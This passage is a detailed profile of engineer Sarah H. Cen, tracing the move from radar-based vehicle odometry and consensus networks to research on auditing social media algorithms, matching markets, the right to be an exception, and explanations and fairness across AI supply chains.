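# Sarah H. Cen: from robotics research to AI accountability and policy

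## Education and robotics research at Princeton and Oxford

Sarah H. Cen is an engineer who studies how outsiders can test AI systems and how law and policy can hold someone accountable for them. Cen has been an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University since 2026, with a joint appointment in electrical and computer engineering and in engineering and public policy. Cen started in control theory (the mathematics of steering systems that change over time), then moved to robotics and spent two years working on how a car can track its own movement using only radar.

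In Cen's later work, AI accountability means determining who owes responsibility to whom for an AI system, and enforcing that responsibility. An algorithmic audit is a systematic test of whether an algorithm or AI system meets a stated requirement. *Living better with algorithms*, a 2022 MIT EECS profile of Cen, gives the example of a requirement that a social media platform not show vastly different public health content to left- and right-leaning users.

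| Years | Institution | Position | Advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | Princeton University | B.S.E., mechanical engineering | Naomi Leonard |
| 2016–2018 | University of Oxford | M.Sc. by Research, engineering science | Paul Newman |
| 2018–2024 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | Ph.D., electrical engineering and computer science | Aleksander Mądry, Devavrat Shah |
| 2021 | DeepMind | Research intern | Karl Tuyls |
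| 2024 or 2025 to 2026 | Stanford University | Postdoctoral researcher | Percy Liang, Daniel E. Ho |
| From 2026 | Carnegie Mellon University | Assistant professor | |

Some of these dates are uncertain. On a personal homepage, Cen dates the Stanford post from 2024, but a recent CV gives 2025–2026, and Stanford RegLab, the law school group where Ho works, lists the post without dates. The homepage also dates the DeepMind internship, which concerned an AI agent for the board game Stratego, to 2016–2018. Those are the Oxford dates, probably copied by accident, and a CV from 2024 puts the internship in 2021. Cen's own 2019 radar paper cites the Oxford thesis as a Ph.D. dissertation, but the CV and the homepage both list a master's by research, which Cen completed in August 2018.

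### Princeton: agreement in a network that keeps changing

For the senior thesis, Cen worked with Leonard and the postdoc Vaibhav Srivastava on choosing leaders in communication networks whose links change, according to Princeton University's *Princeton seniors Cen and Ude awarded Sachs Scholarship* (2015). In *On robustness and leadership in Markov switching consensus networks* (2017), the three worked out how well such a network maintains consensus when its signals are noisy.

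"Consensus" has a narrow meaning here. Each agent in the network (a robot, say, or a sensor) holds a number, and the agents are in consensus when all the numbers are equal. They get there by a kind of continuous averaging. Over a short time dt, agent i's number changes by

dxᵢ = Σⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ) dt + noise

where the sum runs over the agents that i can hear at that moment. The first term pulls neighbours together and the noise pushes them apart, so the numbers never settle exactly and instead hover around agreement.

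The difficulty is that the connections between agents change over time. Cen and colleagues modelled the network as switching at random among a fixed set of connection patterns, with the next pattern depending only on the present one (a Markov chain). From the patterns and the switching rates, they derived how widely the agents' numbers scatter around agreement in the long run. Less scatter means a more robust network. They then added an outside signal, such as a heading for the whole group to follow. Leaders measure the signal directly, though with noise, while followers receive information only from their neighbours. The best leaders are those that minimize the tracking error of the group as a whole.

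Their small examples are more informative than the general formula. Five agents that alternate between a line and a ring do better the more time they spend as a ring, with diminishing returns. The agent in the middle of the line gains nothing from the extra link, because it only adds longer routes to agents it could already reach. A network with three diagrams that are equally good on their own does best by switching among them, and better still by switching faster. In the last example, agent 1 is the best single leader, but agent 3's own number strays least from agreement at the slower of two switching speeds, which shows that the steadiest agent is not always the best leader.

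The paper's formula scores any group of candidate leaders, but it involves inverting a large matrix whose influence, Cen and colleagues acknowledge, is hard to interpret. They left the problem of efficiently finding the best leaders in a large network for later work. The thesis won the prize for the best thesis in Princeton's engineering school.

Cen then went to Oxford on a Sachs Scholarship, planning to work on self-driving vehicles. Cen named safety, reliability and public support as the concerns to address. "Though a student of engineering, I care deeply for sociological issues," Cen told Princeton University at the time.

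### Why use radar, and why so few did

A self-driving car has to track its own movement from moment to moment, a task roboticists call ego-motion estimation, or odometry. In the late 2010s they mostly used cameras, lidar (ranging by laser), GPS and sensors inside the vehicle. Cen and Newman, in *Precise Ego-Motion Estimation with Millimeter-Wave Radar under Diverse and Challenging Conditions* (2018), list how each fails. Rain and fog degrade lidar, and darkness or sudden snow defeats cameras. Ordinary GPS is accurate to three metres at best and struggles near obstructions. Wheel counters and inertial sensors drift. Radar works in the dark and in bad weather, needs no satellites, and detects distant objects.

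Robot builders had used radar mainly as a proximity alarm or a speed gauge. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *Radar for mobile autonomy* attributes this limited use to noisy returns and to lower spatial and temporal resolution than lidar. A radio wave that bounces off a second surface before returning arrives late, so the scan shows an object where there is none. Energy also leaks out sideways and produces echoes from the wrong direction. Engineers call the resulting false detections ghost objects. Radar scans also suffer from speckle and, near large metal surfaces, saturation.

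The 2018 tests used a Navtech radar on the car's roof that turned four times a second. On each turn it took readings in 399 directions and split each direction into 2,000 steps of 25 cm, for a range of 500 m. At 10 metres a second the car travels 2.5 m between scans, so the method has to handle sizeable changes in position.

### From two scans to a movement

Cen and Newman's method is a form of scan matching, which finds the rotation and shift that best align two successive scans. The method has four steps, and the 2019 paper keeps all four but changes how most of them work.

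The first is to extract landmarks. For each direction the radar returns a curve of power against distance. In the 2018 version Cen and Newman subtract a running median to remove the background, treat everything that falls below zero as noise, and estimate from it the noise's standard deviation σ. Each reading p then gets a weight of

1 − exp(−p² / 2σ²)

A reading one standard deviation high keeps 39% of its height, and a reading three standard deviations high keeps 99%. The method applies this weighting to a smoothed copy of the curve and again to the fine detail that smoothing removes, since smoothing alone would blur neighbouring objects into one. Anything still above 2.5 standard deviations counts as a peak, and each peak yields one landmark. An optional filter deletes any peak that looks like a weaker copy of a nearer one, because ghosts usually look like this.

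The earlier procedure needed three or four hand-set parameters and could not handle unstructured places such as forests. In *Radar-only ego-motion estimation in difficult settings via graph matching*, Cen and Newman (2019) cut the parameters to one, the maximum number of landmarks. The new procedure ranks every point in the scan by how bright it is and how flat its surroundings are, then works down the list. It marks off the whole bright stretch around each point, so that a large smear counts only once in each direction. It discards anything with no neighbour in the adjacent directions, because an isolated blip is more likely to be speckle.

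Next, the program matches every landmark in one scan with a single candidate in the other, though many of these matches are wrong. It describes each landmark by the layout of the other landmarks around it, in a form that stays the same when the car turns, and pairs the landmarks with the most similar descriptions. In 2018 the description listed the number of landmarks and their average distance in each angular slice, starting from the fullest slice. In 2019 Cen and Newman used counts by slice and by ring, with a Fourier transform to remove the effect of rotation.

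The third step weeds them out, and it rests on a plain fact about solid objects: they keep their distances from one another however the car moves. Take any two candidate matches, g and h. Let d₁ be the distance in metres between their landmarks in the first scan and d₂ the distance between the supposed partners in the second. The compatibility of the two matches is

C(g,h) = 1 / (1 + |d₁ − d₂|)

This equals 1 when the distances agree perfectly and 0.8 when they differ by 25 cm, one range step of the radar. Now let m be a list of ones and zeros, a one for each match to keep. In the 2019 version the best list is the one that maximises

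(mᵀ C m) / (mᵀ m)

subject to no landmark having two partners. The top adds up the compatibilities among all the matches kept, and the bottom is simply how many there are. A match that fits badly with the rest therefore lowers the score. (The 2018 formula had only the top half. Compatibilities are never negative, so an extra match could not lower that total, and more of the pruning fell to the rule for when to stop.)

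With 1,000 candidates there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists, too many to check, and the problem is NP-hard, which means that no efficient exact method is known. Cen and Newman used a shortcut that Leordeanu and Hebert published in 2005. It lets the entries of m take any value, not just zero or one, so that the answer is the principal eigenvector of C, which a computer can find quickly by repeated multiplication. Each entry of the eigenvector measures how well one match fits with all the others. The program accepts matches from the largest entry downwards, rejects any that reuse a landmark, and stops when the next match would reduce the agreement among those accepted.

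The last step is to estimate the movement with a standard least-squares calculation, which finds the rotation and shift that bring the accepted pairs closest together. In 2018 Cen and Newman then refined this estimate by running the matching a second time, with the scans already roughly aligned and each landmark paired with its nearest neighbour. Their method needs no initial guess of the movement, whereas the usual alternative, iterative closest point, needs a good one because it pairs nearest neighbours from the outset.

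### Three landmarks and one false match

Suppose the first scan has a lamp post P, a sign Q and a wall corner R. P and Q stand 30 m apart, Q and R 40 m, and P and R 50 m. In the second scan the program pairs P and Q correctly but pairs R with a ghost, which lies 40 m from P and 50 m from Q.

The matches for P and Q have a compatibility of 1, because their distance is 30 m both times. P and R were 50 m apart and are now apparently 40 m apart, so that pair gets 1/(1 + 10), or about 0.09. For Q and R the distance goes from 40 m to 50 m, and the result is the same. With each match fully compatible with itself, the table C is:

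| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| **Q** | 1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| **R** | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |

Keeping P and Q gives 4/2 = 2, while keeping all three gives 5.36/3, about 1.79, so the false match, R, should be dropped. The shortcut gives the same result, since the principal eigenvector is roughly (0.70, 0.70, 0.13) and R's entry is by far the smallest. The 2019 stopping rule uses the cosine of the angle between two vectors, one marking the accepted matches and the other listing the support each match gets from them. The cosine is 0.71 with one match, 0.998 with two and 0.88 with three, so the program stops at two.

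R's correct match is lost because each landmark had only one candidate. This hardly matters, since two matched points are enough to determine movement on flat ground, and a real scan provides far more. If P and Q both appear 1.3 m further back than before, the car has moved 1.3 m forward.

### Road tests in Oxford and Iceland

In 2018 Cen and Newman drove 10 km through Oxford and compared the radar's estimates with those from a camera system. The median difference was 0.106 metres per second in speed and 0.321 degrees per second in turning rate, for a car that typically travelled at 5 to 10 metres per second. They also tested both systems in the dark, in the rain and in a crowded indoor space without GPS. The cameras cut out repeatedly in these conditions, while the radar kept working, though less smoothly indoors.

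Cen and Newman's method of estimating a car's motion did worst in narrow streets, where the median turning error rose to 0.517 degrees per second. Two long walls look like two parallel lines in every scan. A program can slide one pair of lines along the other and they still fit, so the scans can seem aligned when the distance travelled is wrong. Cen and Newman noticed that the share of landmarks matched between scans tended to fall when the estimates got worse, which gives at least a rough warning of error.

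For the 2019 paper, they used six routes totalling about 59 km, with GPS as the reference. The errors are medians for the movement between consecutive scans, a quarter of a second apart.

| Route | Length | Error in position | Error in angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford city | 8.36 km | 2.08 cm | 0.060° |
| Oxford backstreets | 2.76 km | 3.62 cm | 0.138° |
| M40 motorway | 19.6 km | 4.80 cm | 0.038° |
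| English countryside | 16.8 km | 4.62 cm | 0.081° |
| Forest, Iceland | 9.37 km | 7.11 cm | 0.114° |
| Boulder field, Iceland | 2.35 km | 8.97 cm | 0.127° |

The paper's main result is a radar error of 5.20 cm and 0.0929 degrees, against 5.77 cm and 0.1032 degrees for cameras. The radar figures are unweighted averages of the six medians above, so two kilometres among boulders count as much as twenty kilometres of motorway. Cen and Newman report that radar was generally slightly less accurate than cameras but much more accurate on the motorway, where the car moved fastest, so its overall lead probably comes from that one route. The radar's errors also varied more from scan to scan, with a standard deviation of 6.60 cm against 5.46 cm. These results suggest that radar was about as good as cameras in fair conditions, which was already a strong result for a sensor that also works at night and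 in the rain.

Part of the remaining error arises because the radar data is two-dimensional. When the car pitches or rolls over rough ground, the method registers the tilt as horizontal movement. Symmetrical scenes also remained a problem. On three of the six routes, Cen and Newman ruled out any movement that would have required more than 8 m/s² of acceleration, a limit that affected about 2 in 10,000 scan matches.

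### How later Oxford work overtook the method

The 2018 paper became a benchmark for later work. In *Masking by Moving* (2019), Barnes, Weston and Posner call it "seminal" and credit it with establishing radar as a feasible complement to other sensors for ego-motion estimation. Rob Weston and Ingmar Posner had previously written a radar paper with Cen. Their new system drops landmarks. A neural network learns to mask noise and moving vehicles, and the program then searches a grid of shifts and rotations for the one at which the two cleaned scans overlap best. The network is trained using the car's true movement, so nobody has to label false radar returns.

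On Oxford streets, this cut the position error by 68%, from 3.72% of the distance travelled to 1.16%, and the turning error by about as much. Over 100 m, the position error fell from about 3.7 m to 1.2 m. These figures are much larger than a few centimetres because small errors between scans add up. Cen's method, at 3.72%, was still competitive with cameras, which had an error of 3.98% in the same test.

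The 68% comes from a comparison with the 2018 method, not the improved one of 2019, and the network was tested on the same streets it had trained on. When Barnes and colleagues tested a coarser version of their model on a part of the route held out of training, its error was 2.78%, compared with 3.63% for Cen's 2018 method, a reduction of a little under a quarter. Cen's hand-designed method did not depend on training streets, but it was sensitive to its settings, and its error more than doubled, to 8.47%, on scans at the radar's full resolution.

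Barnes and Posner (2020), in *Under the Radar*, returned to landmarks but trained a network to choose and describe the points, using only the error in the final position. They report errors up to 45% lower than the best earlier point-based radar odometry, at about ten times the speed. Their system still picks points, pairs them and solves for the movement, as Cen and Newman's did, but learning replaces the hand-written rules for picking and pairing. All these figures date from 2019 and 2020, and they compare Cen and Newman's method with its immediate successors, not with the radar odometry of 2026.

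According to MIT EECS, Cen became curious at Oxford about when and why AI algorithms misbehave. That curiosity led Cen from robotics to MIT in 2018, for a doctorate that ended with a thesis on AI accountability.

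## Doctoral research at MIT and the move to AI accountability

At MIT, Cen joined the Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems to work with Devavrat Shah, wanting a stronger theoretical grounding in information systems. According to MIT EECS, Cen's choice of problems stems from a lecture on ethical AI. The speaker described a self-driving car in a narrow alley, with an elderly woman on one side and a small child on the other, that could not get through without killing one of them. The speaker asked whom the car should hit, and then whether that was the right question. The car could have detected how narrow the alley was on entering it and slowed to a safe speed.

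Cen saw the same pattern in AI safety, where much of the effort went into questions such as liability, which arise after someone has run out of good choices. Cen wanted better safeguards both after harm occurs and "upstream", before anyone faces a bad choice.

Cen's new subject had something in common with the radar work, since an early project with Shah also involved telling a real difference from noise. Aleksander Mądry, a machine-learning researcher, became the second adviser and worked with Cen on a follow-up to that project and on an experiment with music listeners.

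### Turning a written rule into a comparison

Take the earlier example of a rule about health content for left- and right-leaning users. Nobody can test such a rule as it stands. Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, which they presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021, rewrite rules of this kind as comparisons. Let F be the platform's filtering algorithm and x everything it uses to build a feed, such as the user's attributes and the posts available that day. Let x′ be the same except in one respect, so that x describes a left-leaning user and x′ an otherwise identical right-leaning one. The rule becomes:

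F(x) and F(x′) must be similar for every pair (x, x′) in S

where S is the list of pairs that the auditor chooses to test. Cen and Shah call this a counterfactual regulation. It also fits other rules. For job advertisements, the two users differ only in race. For election interference, the auditor compares a user's ordinary feed with the feed the same user would get if all election content came from trusted sources. In none of these cases does an official have to define a good feed.

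The auditor has black-box access, which means it can supply inputs and see the resulting feeds but cannot see the code. The users can be invented, so the auditor needs no personal data. The platform also does not have to take down any posts. But only the platform can run its algorithm on invented users, so the audit still depends on the platform's cooperation.

### What counts as similar

Cen and Shah compare two feeds by what a reader would learn from each, because feeds with no posts in common can still leave the same impression. They treat the m posts in a feed as independent draws from a probability distribution with unknown parameters θ. In the health example, θ could be the share of vaccine posts that recommend vaccination. The reader estimates θ from the feed and later acts on that estimate.

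Users differ in how much a feed changes their beliefs, from stubborn users who are unaffected to credulous ones who are easily swayed. In the thesis defence slides, *Paths to AI Accountability*, Cen (2024) considers studying real users, which is good but costly, and picking one representative user, which is too narrow. The audit instead uses the worst case, the "most gullible user". This user's belief is the minimum-variance unbiased estimate of θ, which is correct on average and varies as little from sample to sample as an unbiased estimate can. If people choose among a finite number of options and have a default, this user is the most likely to abandon the default after seeing a feed. Two feeds that leave this user with similar beliefs should then be safe for everyone else.

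The auditor computes the two estimates, θ̂ and θ̂′, and the distance between them:

D = (θ̂ − θ̂′)ᵀ I (θ̂ − θ̂′)

The platform fails if D exceeds

(2/m) χ²ᵣ(1 − ε)

Here I is the Fisher information, which measures how much information a post carries about θ, and r is the number of parameters. The auditor sets ε, the tolerated rate of false alarms. The threshold follows from a standard result. In a long feed, each estimate has a variance of about I⁻¹/m, so the difference between two estimates has twice that variance. If the true parameters are equal, mD/2 follows a chi-squared distribution with r degrees of freedom and exceeds χ²ᵣ(1 − ε) with probability ε.

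With a single share as the parameter, I is 1/(θ(1 − θ)). For feeds of 100 vaccine posts and ε = 5%, the threshold is 0.077. Some invented cases show how the test behaves:

| Pro-vaccination posts, left-leaning user | Pro-vaccination posts, right-leaning user | D, with I from the left / right feed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50 | 0.190 / 0.160 | Fail |
| 60 | 50 | 0.042 / 0.040 | Pass |
| 95 | 85 | 0.211 / 0.078 | Fail |

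The last two rows have the same ten-point gap, but chance produces such a gap easily when opinion in the feeds is mixed and rarely when it is nearly unanimous. The threshold also depends on feed length. In feeds of 30 posts it rises to 0.256, and a split of 70% to 50% passes.

The audit enforces a property that Cen and Shah call decision robustness. It concerns a hypothetical person who faces the same decisions in two worlds that differ only in the person's feed, such as whether to get vaccinated, whom to vote for, or which shoes to buy. If the algorithm is decision-robust, an observer who saw both sets of decisions could not tell, with confidence 1 − ε, which feed led to which set. The auditor never has to observe any real decisions.

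As feeds grow without limit, the audit fails a compliant platform with probability at most ε. When θ is a single number, no other unbiased test with the same false-alarm rate catches more violations. When θ has several parameters, this holds only approximately. The guarantee mainly protects platforms from false accusations. A pass means the auditor found too little evidence of a difference, which is weak assurance when the feed is short.

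### When passing costs nothing

Cen and Shah prove that a platform can sometimes pass the audit without losing any revenue. Suppose revenue depends only on a feed's average slant, and the slants of its posts follow a bell curve around that average with standard deviation σ. The Fisher information for the average is 1/σ², so doubling σ cuts D to a quarter. The platform can keep the average slant that earns the most from each user and pass by widening the range of posts in both feeds. This is why Cen and Shah say the audit gives platforms a reason to show diverse content.

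The result requires some feature of the feed that affects the Fisher information but not revenue, and enough posts to vary that feature. This is demanding, since diversity would reduce revenue if people scroll past views they dislike. The theorem also applies only to feeds of finite length, because the threshold shrinks towards zero as m grows, but the false-alarm guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely long feeds. The paper contains no experiments to test whether both hold well enough at realistic lengths. In slides on the National Academies website, Cen and Shah report that they have also run a live audit.

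Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023) tested the idea in simulation in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*. They also replaced the second user with a baseline, the feed the same person would see without filtering, such as a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts. Each simulated feed had 30 posts, each represented by a number. Feeds whose average differed from the baseline passed more often when their spread was slightly larger. The simulation confirms the mechanism, but it relied on an assumed revenue curve.

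### Objections to the audit

The pairs in S are hard to choose, and Cen lists this among the audit's limitations. If the auditor changes a field marked "politics" but not the user's click history, a platform that infers politics from clicks would return much the same feed and pass. If the auditor changes the history as well, the two users differ in many ways, and it becomes unclear which differences the rule forbids.

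Comparing feeds also does not show whether the advice in them is good. If both users get the same false claims about vaccines, the platform passes. The auditor can partly fix this by using a feed of trusted sources as one side of the comparison, but somebody has to decide which sources to trust. Cen and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in the 2023 baseline. If someone follows conspiracy theorists, the baseline contains conspiracy theories, and the filtered feed may contain them too. Cen and colleagues recommend other regulations alongside theirs.

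In *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, Huleihel and Refael (2022) object to the audit's use of a worst case, the most gullible user. They argue that this user comes from a model and may be more gullible than any real person, so the audit would find too many violations. They add that fake accounts could distort the audit and that it would stop people from changing their minds gradually. These last two points seem weaker. The most gullible user is a formula, so no fake account can take its place, and the audit compares two feeds, so opinions can drift as long as both feeds would move them the same way.

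Huleihel and Refael's objection about time is more serious. The audit treats feeds at different times as independent, so a platform could comply only on the day of the test, and the auditor would have to repeat the test endlessly. They propose to track feeds over time and average the influence across users, but averaging can hide a strong effect on a few people.

Cen and colleagues argue that their approach respects trade secrets and is compatible with the First Amendment and Section 230, the American statute that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. Unlike rules against "harmful" content, a similarity rule does not lead cautious platforms to delete innocent posts, which answers the worry about users' speech. A platform could still argue that the arrangement of a feed is its own speech, and that a limit on how far feeds may differ restricts it. The American think tank R Street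 argues in *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* (2025) that many attempts to regulate feed algorithms raise serious First Amendment concerns.

### Matching people who are still learning what they want

Platforms also decide which worker gets which internship and which advertiser reaches which user. Participants often learn their preferences only by trying different matches, and competition can prevent them from doing so. Cen and Shah (2021) asked in *Regret, stability & fairness in matching markets with bandit learners* whether everyone can still do well in the long run.

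A matching is stable if no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their current partners. A participant's regret is what they lose over time compared with their best stable matching, and it counts as low if it grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Liu and colleagues had shown in 2020 that a platform cannot guarantee both stability and low regret for every participant. A market may have several stable matchings, and the one that is best for workers can be worst for employers, so the side that gets its worse matching loses a little in every round.

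Cen and Shah avoid this result by allowing transfers of money or effort. In their simplest scheme, the partner who values the match more gives the other half the difference. If an athlete values a coach at 10 and the coach values the athlete at 4, the athlete gives the coach 3 and both end up with 7. Since the two members of any pair now value it equally, only one stable matching remains. They prove that the market is then stable, that everyone has low regret, and that total welfare is at least half the maximum. The outcome is also fair in their sense, meaning that no one has high regret while others have low regret. However, a fee proportional to each person's own interest does not remove the impossibility.

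"Low regret" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because the benchmark includes the payments. An athlete who pays a lot for every lesson can have low regret and still be worse off than in a market without payments. Cen and Shah dispute the excuse that a platform which serves some people badly could not have done otherwise, but they do not recommend particular payments.

### Listeners who train their recommender

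Most recommendation systems rest on the assumption that a person's reaction to a song depends on the song alone. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption with 750 participants and a custom-built music player. They told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and the other half only that the study would use their behaviour to learn about people's tastes in music. Everyone first listened as they normally would. Before a second session, the researchers randomly gave each participant one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned. They controlled the actual recommendations, so differences in behaviour had to come from what participants believed.

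Participants who heard that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes clicked those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who heard that it mainly used listening time. Behaviour also differed between people who expected recommendations and people who did not, which Cen and colleagues take as evidence that participants were trying to improve their recommendations rather than just obliging the experimenters. In a survey afterwards, nearly half described doing something similar on real platforms, such as ignoring a song they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones. The effect could be smaller on real platforms, where people have to guess how the algorithm works.

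The finding matters to platforms because they train their algorithms on this behaviour. Using a game-theoretic model presented at the defence, Cen showed that data gathered under one algorithm can give an arbitrarily bad estimate of how a platform would perform under another. The platform cannot tell whether a user skipped a cat video because they dislike cats or because they worried that watching it would bring more cat videos. Cen calls a platform trustworthy if users have no incentive to behave strategically and still receive at least a set payoff. Such a platform keeps its users and gets data that better reflects their preferences.

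### The right to be an exception

An accurate algorithm can still be wrong about a particular person. In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue that a judge, lender or employer should not presume that a rule learned from data suits the individual. The decision-maker owes more care as the possible harm grows. A cursory look is enough for a trivial decision, but if the harm could be severe, the decision-maker should presume that the person is an exception and inflict the harm only once sufficiently confident that the person is not one.

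The precedent comes from American criminal law. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences, and in *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978), it required courts to consider defendants individually before sentencing them to death. Cen and Raghavan accept that human judges generalize too, but a widely used hiring algorithm can reject the same person everywhere. Human employers make different mistakes, so an applicant overlooked by one may interest another.

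Cen and Raghavan ask decision-makers to weigh individualization, uncertainty and harm. Individualization means using more of the relevant facts about a person. It helps, but it can backfire. For example, a medical program that compares patients by their height and weight in every year of life will find few similar patients to learn from. Some uncertainty also remains whatever the data. Cen and Raghavan imagine an official deciding at birth whether to confine a child for life as a future murderer. The official would know far too little even after using every fact available that day.

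Accuracy is an average, so high accuracy is not enough to justify a decision about one person. At her thesis defence, Cen cited the case of Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant who argued that the use of a secret algorithm violated due process. The court replied that Loomis knew the inputs and outputs, and that the algorithm's use of gender improved accuracy. Cen argued that an individual will always lose on that ground. A defendant could also invoke the proposed right without proving an error. Someone jailed without bail can never show that they would have appeared in court, but they can ask whether the judge was certain enough to refuse bail.

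The most damaging objection is that if nobody can identify the exceptions in advance, as Cen and Raghavan themselves argue, a decision-maker can never rule one out, and the right seems to forbid any harmful decision. Cen replies that not everyone is an exception, and that decision-makers must consider the possibility and be more certain when the potential harm is greater. This is coherent, but it turns the right into a standard of proof, so its effect depends on where that standard is set. Setting it is harder when other people could be harmed, since caution towards a defendant may put a victim at risk. Cen allows the right to be weighed against other people's interests, and suggests starting from existing tests of harm, such as the risk categories in the EU's AI Act.

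### The 2024 thesis

Cen defended the thesis on 2 August 2024 before Mądry, Shah and Raghavan. Cen had announced the defence with the subtitle "Making AI Fit for Humans Through Design, Incentives, and Evidence". The final version has "Design, Measurement, and the Law", which Cen treats as three aspects of AI accountability.

Design comes first, because a developer needs a definition of responsible behaviour to build towards. The studies in that part define trustworthiness, fairness and social welfare. Measurement provides evidence of how systems behave in practice. Cen includes in this part the social media audit, the music experiment and a method for estimating the effect of an action on individuals when it spills over to others. MIT EECS gives the example of two neighbouring counties, only one of which requires masks. If people from both meet every week at a football game, comparing infection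 rates will not show the effect of the masks.

The part on law deals with the incentive to act on that evidence. It discusses the right to be an exception and examines how secrecy and lack of access obstruct auditors. All of this work rests on a view of AI as a tool, which lets Cen apply familiar ideas of responsibility and liability to the people who build and use it. At the defence, Cen acknowledged that some people dispute this view but did not address their arguments.

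## AI supply chains and policy advice

Treating AI as a tool puts responsibility on the people who build it, but most AI products now have several builders. One company trains a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt), a second supplies data, a third rents out computing power, and a fourth turns the result into a product for sale. Cen calls this network of organisations and components the AI supply chain. Companies nearer the source of a component are upstream, and those nearer the final product and its users are downstream. Cen began writing about these chains in early 2023, midway through a doctorate, while helping to prepare testimony for Congress.

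### Testimony and a blog in 2023

On 8 March 2023, Mądry appeared at a House technology subcommittee hearing on whether the country was ready for a "tech revolution". According to MIT News, Mądry told Representative Gerald Connolly that the government had to start asking questions, and was "extremely worried" about the future of AI if it did not. In June, Mądry testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on AI and human rights.

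Cen's CV lists both written testimonies as joint work with Mądry, Andrew Ilyas and Luis Videgaray, a former foreign minister of Mexico who teaches at MIT. The group posted both texts on the blog *Thoughts on AI Policy* under the same four names, but the bylines do not show who wrote what.

The same blog published the series *On AI Deployment*, which opened in April 2023 with posts on why deployment and supply chains matter. By August the series included *Three proposals for regulating AI*, which Cen wrote with Videgaray and the MIT researchers Aspen Hopkins and Isabella Struckman. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Cen, Gailmard and colleagues write that the 2023 work drew attention to the growing number of specialised upstream providers and what they mean for market power and regulation.

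### A medical app as a graph

In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) expressed the idea as a directed graph, which they could analyse mathematically. Each node is a component, in their case a model or a dataset, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the second depends on the first.

One of their examples is an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. Organisation A trains a large language model. Organisation B, the app's developer, fine-tunes that model by training it further on records from hospitals C and D. The graph has four nodes, with arrows running from the language model and the two sets of records to the fine-tuned transcription model.

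Blame is hard to assign even in this small graph. If the app leaves an allergy out of a summary, the fault could lie in A's model, in either hospital's records or in B's training, and the finished model does not show which. Hopkins and colleagues compare the mixture to a blended soup rather than to Lego bricks, which keep their shape. B may also not know that A already trained on some of C's records, which could make the app overconfident about those patients. If A updates its model and the app breaks, B may be unable to fix it alone. Graphs can also contain loops. If a developer trains the next version of a language model on text published by products built on the current one, writing can become more uniform.

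### Explanations that pass through several hands

Suppose the law requires an employer to explain why its hiring tool rejected someone. The tool might use one supplier's model to read the application and another's to extract the important facts, and the employer cannot freely examine either model. Hopkins and colleagues assume that each supplier passes on an explanation of its own model and that the employer combines these explanations.

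The explanations in question are local and linear. A common method called LIME changes the inputs slightly, many times over, and fits a straight line to the changes in the output. The result might be that an extra year of experience raises a score by 0.2. To combine explanations along a chain, the employer multiplies the slopes, as in the chain rule of calculus, and the errors multiply with them. For a chain of d models, the expected squared error of the combined explanation is at most

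C₃ᵈ⁻¹ e + C₄ (1 + C₃ + … + C₃ᵈ⁻²)

Here e is the expected squared error of the explanation at the top of the chain. C₃ and C₄ depend on how strongly the models respond to their inputs, how many numbers each explanation contains, and how noisy the estimates are. Hopkins and colleagues prove that this bound is tight, so the error can grow exponentially with the length of the chain.

How fast the error grows depends on C₃. In the simplest case, every model turns one number into another with a true slope of 1, and each supplier's estimate of that slope is typically off by 20%, independently of the others. The combined estimate is then typically off by 20% for one model, 47% for five and 69% for ten. C₃ is 1.04 here, and the error grows slightly faster than the square root of the chain's length. The error grows explosively only if C₃ is larger, which is more likely when models have many inputs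 and suppliers estimate their explanations from few samples.

The theorem covers only chains in a straight line, so Hopkins and colleagues used simulations to study branching ones. They built trees of small neural networks, trained them on synthetic data with 12 features, and varied the depth of the tree and the number of suppliers feeding each model. In each of 50 trials, they explained 100 decisions twice, once with access to the whole system and once by combining the suppliers' explanations. The two sets of explanations agreed less as the trees grew deeper and wider.

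They also measured how much a rejected person would have to change, following each explanation, to get a different decision. The combined explanation consistently required larger changes. An applicant could therefore work on the wrong things because the employer's suppliers each made small errors. Part of the disagreement comes from LIME itself, since the explanation with full access was also estimated from as few as 50 samples.

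An employer could avoid the problem by querying the upstream models directly, but LIME can need thousands of queries, and each one costs money. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that a legal duty to explain works only if chains stay short and narrow or if upstream companies meet accuracy standards that tighten as chains grow. The second option puts obligations on companies that never dealt with the applicant.

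### Fairness choices made upstream

The second case study concerns a developer who fine-tunes a model that someone else has trained to be fair. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning can undo this training. Hopkins and colleagues argue that undoing it has a downside, which suggests that the upstream choice still matters.

In their theory, the downstream developer keeps the upstream model's internal features and learns only new weights r for combining them. Let εₚ measure how much the upstream model's predictions still depend on a sensitive attribute, such as sex, and let εᵥ measure the same for the downstream model. The downstream developer also wants to limit dependence on a second attribute, which ηᵥ measures. Then

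(εᵥ / εₚ) C₅ ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ ηᵥ C₆

where ‖r‖ is the overall size of the weights. If the upstream developer has made εₚ very small, a downstream developer who wants the first attribute back needs large weights. The right-hand side allows large weights only if ηᵥ is large too, so the developer has to give up some of the second kind of fairness.

In the experiment, models had to tell water birds from land birds in pictures without relying on the background, which stood in for the sensitive attribute. Hopkins and colleagues trained base models with three kinds of fairness penalty at strengths from 0 to 25.6, then fine-tuned each one under its own range of penalties, for a total of more than 10,000 models. For each downstream model, they plotted accuracy against the fairness gap, the difference between the model's average predictions for the two groups.

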